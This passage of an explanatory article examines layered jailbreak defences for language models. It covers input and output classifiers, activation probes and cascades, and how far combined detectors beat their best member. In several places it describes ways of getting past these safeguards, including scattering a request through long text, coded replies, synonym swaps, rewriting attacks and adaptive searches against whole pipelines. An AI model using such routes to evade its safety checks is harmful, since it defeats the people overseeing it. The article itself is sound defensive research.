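Squaring gives high scores more influence. The root mean square is close to the ordinary average when the three scores agree, as they do in the first four turns. At the fifth turn, the harmless-looking message lowers the average to 0.67, just below the threshold, but the root mean square stays above it.

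Adding 0.05 whenever the average has risen for two turns in a row would also catch the last turn, by raising its score to 0.72. But a teacher who asked the first four questions would get the same addition, and their score at the fourth turn would be 0.57, still within the cautious range. If the addition were 0.20, the service would refuse them.

A veto rule could block the fifth turn based on the history alone, before the model wrote anything. That would be quicker, but it would make the service more vulnerable to the history detector's mistakes, since the detector has to predict what the reply will contain. A more careful rule would hold back the reply when the history score is high, then check the reply before deciding whether to release it.

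The service also needs a rule for what happens after a refusal. If it ignores the refusal, the user can try other wordings. If it blocks the rest of the conversation, one false alarm blocks every later message. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, independently, in 20-message conversations. Without a permanent block, users lose 0.5% of their messages. With one, 9.5% of harmless conversations are cut off, and users lose 5.1% of their messages.

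A permanent block also does little against someone who opens a new chat. It might still suit a service where a single successful attack could be disastrous. An ordinary chatbot would do better to lower its threshold for the next few turns, so that it is more likely to catch a reworded request but can still answer unrelated questions.

### Catching at the output what the input missed

An output check should be most useful against attacks that the input check misses. Chang and colleagues measured this with GuardrailAgent, a defence that runs language-model agents before and after the protected model.

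The system uses a veto rule, since either the input agent or the output agent can block. The input agent first compares the prompt with stored jailbreaks and scores it by its similarity to the three closest. If the prompt passes, the agent compares it with summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers, which may help it catch jailbreaks with new wording. The output agent first looks for a refusal in the model's reply. If there is none, it compares the reply with stored replies from successful jailbreaks.

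Of all the attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% at the input and 93.9% overall. Many of these attacks would have failed anyway, so the researchers also tested the system on only those that had obtained harmful replies.

| Defence | Missed at input | Share of misses caught at output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
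| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

If 1,000 such attacks arrived, GuardrailAgent's input agent would stop 863 and miss 137. The output agent would catch about 22 of those 137 and let 115 harmful replies through, so the second check is useful but far from reliable.

The output agent's rate may be low because it compares each reply with stored replies, and a harmful reply need not resemble any of them. AutoDefense, which uses several agents to examine only the reply, caught 47.3% of the same successful attacks. If it also caught 47.3% of those that GuardrailAgent's input agent missed, the two together would catch 92.8%. The researchers did not test this pairing, and the missed attacks may also be harder than average for AutoDefense to catch.

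GuardrailAgent also uses the output check to improve the input check. When the output agent catches an attack that the input agent missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for its collection of known jailbreaks. When the collection started empty, the input agent's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The method worked best on attacks that reuse a template. It was much less effective against PAIR and a similar attack, TAP, which rewrite each prompt and so vary the wording more.

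This feedback could also spread mistakes. If the output agent wrongly flags a medical answer and the system stores the question, the input agent may start blocking similar questions. An operator could reduce this risk by testing each flagged question against known harmless prompts before storing it.

GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. A language model wrote the prompts, some of which involved role-play. GuardrailAgent's input check took 6.8 seconds and its output check 3.6 seconds. Most of that delay came from calls to an outside model, so a service that hosted its own model might reduce it. A request that goes through both checks costs about $0.009.

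The detection rates also depend on the model behind the agents. The system detected 93.9% of all attacks with GPT-4.1-mini and 87.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose older models with weak safety training to protect, which gave the detectors more successful attacks to find. A newer model would refuse more of these attacks, and those that still worked might be harder to detect.

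The researchers' tests included some attacks aimed at the defence. Replacing words with synonyms helped prompts avoid a match with stored jailbreaks, but the input agent's overall detection rate rose. They suggest that such changes may also weaken the patterns used to compare prompts with attack strategies, but that would lower detection, so it doesn't explain the rise. An attacker who also changed the strategy, or used the final verdict to choose the next attempt, would be a harder test.

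### Arrangements that laboratories report using

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe several layers of protection, including some that can block a reply and others that work later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before GPT-6 Astra was released, lists three layers against cyber abuse: the model's trained refusals, external classifiers, and detection after the conversation. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. For Astra, it strengthened the model's refusals and made the safeguards better at using context from several conversations.

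OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals across conversations. OpenAI tested Astra with this safeguard on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can refuse them a wider range of dual-use requests. Information about the user can greatly change the result of the earlier calculation. For an ordinary user, with a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack, flags from two of the four detectors gave a probability of 5.6%. If the starting chance for a flagged user is one in 100, the same two detector flags give 86%. However, flagged users who have done nothing wrong will have more of their legitimate dual-use questions refused.

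The system card's jailbreak tests use Astra without its production classifiers, so the results measure only the refusal layer, not how much the classifiers add.

Anthropic appears to use a cascade for cyber requests. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that reads activations on all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. This description is secondhand, but it is consistent with running the check that needs less compute first.

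The policy behind the classifier can change without altering this structure. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that they let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic made the same exception for Fable 5.1. NeuralTrust describes a programme that can lift some blocks for approved security professionals.

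A safeguard can send a flagged request to another model instead of answering normally or refusing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions a safeguard covering the development of advanced language models that hands the request to an Opus model. When the fallback model is less capable, a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

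Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response, according to its risk report. An earlier safeguards report from Anthropic explains why checking replies after delivery can still help. The company expected the attackers who most concerned it to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A slower, more powerful classifier could therefore identify their jailbreak after the first few replies, in time to interrupt the rest of the project, though it would not help against an attacker who needed only one answer.

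## Whether a combination beats its best member

A common argument for using several detectors compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack of slices has no hole all the way through if the holes are in different places. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use this comparison for the checks that Anthropic built around its Claude models. The argument depends on four assumptions:

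1. Detectors miss different attacks. If one disguise fools them all, extra detectors add nothing.
2. A single input has to get past all of them. This is true of a veto rule but not of an average or a vote.
3. Harmless requests still get through when there are more checks.
4. The attacker cannot adapt to the whole system. Someone who can test prompts against every detector at once will look for whatever the detectors have in common.

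Under a veto rule, where any detector can block a request, adding a detector may block more attacks or harmless requests, but it can't unblock any. Adding one that flags every request would catch every attack, but the combination would be useless because it would also block every harmless request. A fair test sets the combination and its best member to flag the same share of harmless requests, then compares how many attacks each misses.

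### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two detectors check the same prompts, and separately miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent. If the detectors have the same miss rate, it is 1 when they miss exactly the same attacks.

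If each detector misses 20% of attacks, the product p₁p₂ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Both detectors then miss 4% of attacks if their misses are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1. The added detector therefore catches 80%, 40% or none of the attacks that the other one misses, respectively. GuardrailAgent's output check was closer to the last case, catching only about 16% of the successful attacks that its input check had missed.

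Misses can be correlated even if the detectors work in unrelated ways, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and two detectors each miss 5% of the easy attacks and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 0.25% of the easy attacks and 12.25% of the hard ones get past both. That is 6.25% of all attacks, compared with 4% if the misses were independent overall.

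A weak detector adds little to a strong one, even when their misses are independent. If the strong detector misses 3% of attacks and the weak one misses 72%, about 2.2% of attacks get past both when their misses are independent, and 3% do when the weak detector misses everything the strong one does. With miss rates this far apart, the correlation between their misses can't exceed about 0.11, so a low correlation may look like independence even when the weak detector contributes nothing.

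### Whether detectors miss different attacks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on published jailbreaks. Nearly every type of attack could be detected by at least one filter. The table shows how many prompts got past five of the filters in two of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. CodeChameleon presents a request as a programming task, and AdvPrompter uses a trained model to add a readable suffix.

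| Filter | CodeChameleon prompts passed | AdvPrompter prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 100% | 3% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 61% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 76% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 20% | 5% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% |

GradSafe and InjecGuard complement each other well. If either could block a prompt, no CodeChameleon prompts and at most 3% of AdvPrompter prompts would get through. But PromptGuard alone stopped nearly all prompts from both attacks, so no combination could do noticeably better on them. The choice between PromptGuard and the pair would depend on their false alarms, which pass rates don't measure.

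*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared two very different detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. One was an activation probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request.

| Test prompts | Error measured | Probe | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
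| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Escalating conversations | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks, and the prompted model did better on conversations and stories. We can't tell from these rates whether the two detectors missed different prompts within each row. If their misses were independent, about 9% of the attacks rewritten as stories would get past both detectors, but the share could be as high as 20.7%.

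The researchers joined the two detectors in a cascade. The probe is used alone when its score is very low or very high, and the prompted model classifies the requests in between. Because the prompted model can clear a request that the probe scores as mildly suspicious, the cascade can reduce both false alarms and misses, which a veto rule cannot do. With the prompted model classifying about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as running the prompted model on every request.

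The improvement is uncertain. The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. The error bars of most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings by comparing results on the test data. They report that their methods did not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### From two classifiers to one

Anthropic's 2025 system had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that scored the reply at every token. Both were language models fine-tuned on examples that came from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content.

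Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail of an unrestricted model. But this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so the result is weak evidence about a usable system. A later version, which blocked chemical-weapons content, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

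The researchers also tested parts of the prototype on a sample of the participants' prompts. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the other two layers had missed. This is good evidence that the classifiers missed different attacks, but the test probably favours the pair, because the participants had been attacking both classifiers at once. Someone who faced only the input classifier could have concentrated on defeating it.

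Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses of this design. An attacker could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a longer text, so that each part looked harmless to the input classifier. An attacker could also have the model reply in coded terms that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive. Neither classifier could compare the prompt with the reply, so the two layers were less independent than they looked.

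Such disguises often make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates them, using the prompt as context. The table compares this classifier with the old pair and two later systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

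| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

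The exchange classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the old pair and refused less traffic. If anything, this comparison favours one detector given all the evidence over two that are each given half, but the counts are too small to be sure. At the old pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance alone.

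The two-stage cascade runs a smaller exchange classifier on all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Its purpose is to save computation, since it can't catch an attack that the second stage would miss. The cascade matched the single exchange classifier's vulnerability rate while cutting computation by a factor of 5.4, although much of the saving came from a newer second-stage model. Outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for this system.

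### Adding a probe

The fourth system adds a linear probe that reads the protected model's activations at every layer. The probe is awkward to train because it must give a score after every token, while each label describes a whole exchange. An exchange labelled harmful may open with several harmless sentences.

To deal with this, Anthropic's researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would not trigger a flag. They also focused training on the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the probe was not penalized for rating a harmless opening as harmless. Both changes improved detection, and combining them worked best.

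The researchers estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need roughly 21,000 times as many.

They then compared the probe, two fine-tuned exchange classifiers and pairs of these detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. They combined each pair with a weighted average of the two scores, and set every detector and every pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

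The probe alone did almost as well as the larger classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two gave a substantially lower attack success rate than either alone. Averaging the larger and smaller classifiers helped much less. The probe, the larger classifier and their average all refused the same share of WildChat conversations, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that a combination can beat its best member.

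Averaging two detectors' scores can work better than using either detector alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose each detector flags scores above 3. An attack scores 2 on the first and 5 on the second, while a harmless request scores −4 and 4. The first detector misses the attack, and the second flags both requests. The attack averages 3.5 and the harmless request averages 0, so applying the same threshold to the average flags only the attack. If harmless requests rarely score high on both detectors, the operator can also lower the threshold for the average without adding false alarms.

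The researchers explain the result with rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors order the attacks from least to most suspicious. It was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two classifiers. The probe and the classifiers had the same training examples, so the probe probably got different evidence from reading the protected model's activations. Rank correlation covers all scores, but ρ in the formula covers only misses at a chosen threshold, so rank correlation can't be used to calculate how many attacks both detectors would miss.

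The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to report the result, which makes the pairs look better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the pair that combines the probe with the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well. A more serious problem is that the attacks were recordings, and their creators had not tried to evade this probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

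In the production version, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the exchange classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month-long background trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If 100 of that million were attacks, at most 20% of the flags could be correct.

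Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against this system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result, but only weak evidence that the system is better than its predecessors. At the exchange classifier's rate, participants would have found about 1.8 vulnerabilities on average in the same number of attempts. At the old pair's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one.

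The conditions also changed between tests. For the two most recent systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, reduced rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, replaced four of the eight target questions, and gave participants practice questions with grading guides. Some of these changes made the task easier, and others gave participants less reason to report partial successes. The protected models changed as well. Anthropic argues that its comparison of the first two systems is still sound because robustness depends largely on the classifiers, but a newer model may refuse more attacks on its own.

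Participants attacked only complete systems, never the probe or the newer exchange classifier alone, so the human tests can't show whether the final combination beats its best member. All the tests also concerned weapons. Most everyday requests are far from that subject, which probably makes it easier to keep false alarms low than it would be for fraud or cybercrime.

### Seven safeguards around an open model

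In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested more layers on a much weaker model, Vicuna-7B. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and an automated search that assembled fluent prompts and took account of whichever safeguard it was attacking.

The seven safeguards were a windowed perplexity filter, a token-anomaly filter, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked prompts and replies, two activation probes, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and a version of SmoothLLM's vote over altered copies of the prompt. The researchers set the thresholds for the filters and probes to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. The table also gives results for an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, and for 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

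| Safeguard | Success, fluent search | Success, rewriting model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Altered copies and vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

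Only the guard model offered much protection against the fluent search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the 300 prompts from the search.

To find out whether safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed used three measures:

- Same request: the attacker tailors prompts to each safeguard, and the researchers check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
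- Same prompt: both safeguards receive identical prompts. This is the situation that the formula describes.
- Whole stack: the attacker searches for prompts that defeat all the safeguards together.

On the same-request measure, pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Much of this correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. For the same reason, two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62. Controlling for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards were not independent, but the study found no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness in the way they worked.

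The other safeguards don't complement the guard model, even though pairs that included it had correlations of at most 0.11. The guard model had a failure rate of 3% and the perplexity filter 72%, and 0.11 is about the highest correlation possible with those rates. The published figures imply that all nine attempts that beat the guard model involved requests that also got past the filter in the same run.

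In the same-prompt test, the perplexity filter and early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts from the searches. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, and the token-anomaly filter 7. To avoid misreading such a correlation, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also running the same prompts on the unprotected model.

### What the assembled stacks achieved

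The next table gives attack success rates against whole stacks under the fluent search. The prediction is the share of requests that succeeded against every member when the researchers attacked each member separately.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
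| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

No pair beat its stronger member, and some did slightly worse. A veto rule can't do worse on a fixed set of prompts, but the researchers ran a new search against each pair, and different searches find different prompts. None of the four pairs included the guard model, so the result applies to safeguards that let most of these attacks through, and combining two of those was unlikely to achieve much.

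The six-member stack did better than its strongest member, at 57% compared with 65%, but the 95% intervals (51–62% and 59–70%) overlap, so the true improvement could be very small. With all seven safeguards, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded, compared with 9 of 300 against the guard model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but for the pairs, chance variation between searches is enough to explain it. Suppose an attacker runs two searches against a model with no safeguards. Each succeeds on 74% of requests, and the correlation between them is 0.62. By the formula, both succeed on only about 67% of requests, which is close to the predictions for three of the four pairs. The practical warning still holds, because someone who multiplies or intersects separate test results will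 overestimate how much a stack blocks.

Interactions between members explain some of the stack's refusals. The seven-member stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the guard model alone. At least one member refused 60 of those prompts when tested separately, so the stack refused another 23 that every member allowed on its own. The refusal-encouraging prompt and the altered copies both change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

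Adding six safeguards more than tripled refusals on the matched prompts and prevented two successful attacks out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusals would be less common in ordinary traffic.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. The fluent search succeeded in about 15% of attempts against the unprotected model and in none of 300 against the full stack. The guard model alone let through about 1%. Without the guard model, the six-member stack let through 6.3%, more than the 5.3% let through by its strongest member alone. The full stack also refused every harmless prompt, but the unprotected model already refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts.

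### When the attack changes

The rewriting attack reverses the ranking of the safeguards. The guard model let through 3% of attempts under the fluent search but 19% under the rewriting attack, even though the rewriting attack made a median of 24 tries per request and the fluent search made 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard flagged the fluent prompts because of their stock jailbreak phrases, while the rewritten requests looked harmless.

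The guard model made little measurable difference against the rewriting attack, since 81% of attempts failed with it and 78% failed with no safeguard. The refusal-encouraging prompt, which was useless against the fluent search, reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%.

This supports combining detectors, because the best single detector depends on the attack. An operator who tested only the fluent search would keep the guard model and drop the refusal-encouraging prompt, but the guard model hardly helped against rewritten requests. Using both might protect against both attacks, but the researchers did not test that pair. The refusal-encouraging prompt alone also caused the model to refuse 39% of the matched harmless prompts.

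An attacker can also adapt to a combination. *STACK* (2026) reports that an attack aimed at a whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, although the pipeline had stopped every ordinary attack on the same set of requests.

The software that connects the detectors can also fail. During Anthropic's 2025 test, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the replies, but a programming error still sent participants up to 128 more tokens, which better detectors would not have prevented.

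### Why both studies can be right

Anthropic's probe and exchange classifier were both good at detecting the test attacks, so each had a realistic chance of catching what the other missed. Most of the stacks in the seven-safeguard study lacked two strong members, because one safeguard blocked nearly everything under the fluent search and most of the others blocked almost nothing. With failure rates of 3% and 72%, even complete independence would lower the attack success rate by less than one percentage point, which a test with 300 attempts would probably not detect.

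The rules for combining the detectors also differed. Anthropic averaged two scores and set a threshold on the average that kept false alarms at a chosen rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed let each safeguard block requests on its own, so each one added its own false alarms. Two of the safeguards also changed the model's input. The 83% refusal rate comes from that particular stack and doesn't apply to a weighted average of a probe and a classifier.

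The recorded attacks in Anthropic's direct comparison were also easier in one respect, because they had not been designed to defeat the probe, while the fluent search worked against each safeguard it faced. This difference can matter a lot. In the seven-safeguard study, the middle-layer probe caught most plain requests but none of the optimised prompts. Anthropic's probe used every layer and much more specialised training data, so it may be harder to evade, but a comparison on recorded attacks can't establish that.

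Neither result applies everywhere. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two old 7-billion-parameter models, 100 requests and only single-turn attacks. Their automated graders were also unreliable on difficult replies, so differences of a few percentage points are doubtful, but grading errors can't explain the gap between 3% and 74%. Anthropic tested far more capable models, but only on weapons-related requests. To compare a combination with its best member under realistic conditions, researchers would have to set both to the same false positive rate and give attackers equal time to adapt to each, which neither study did.
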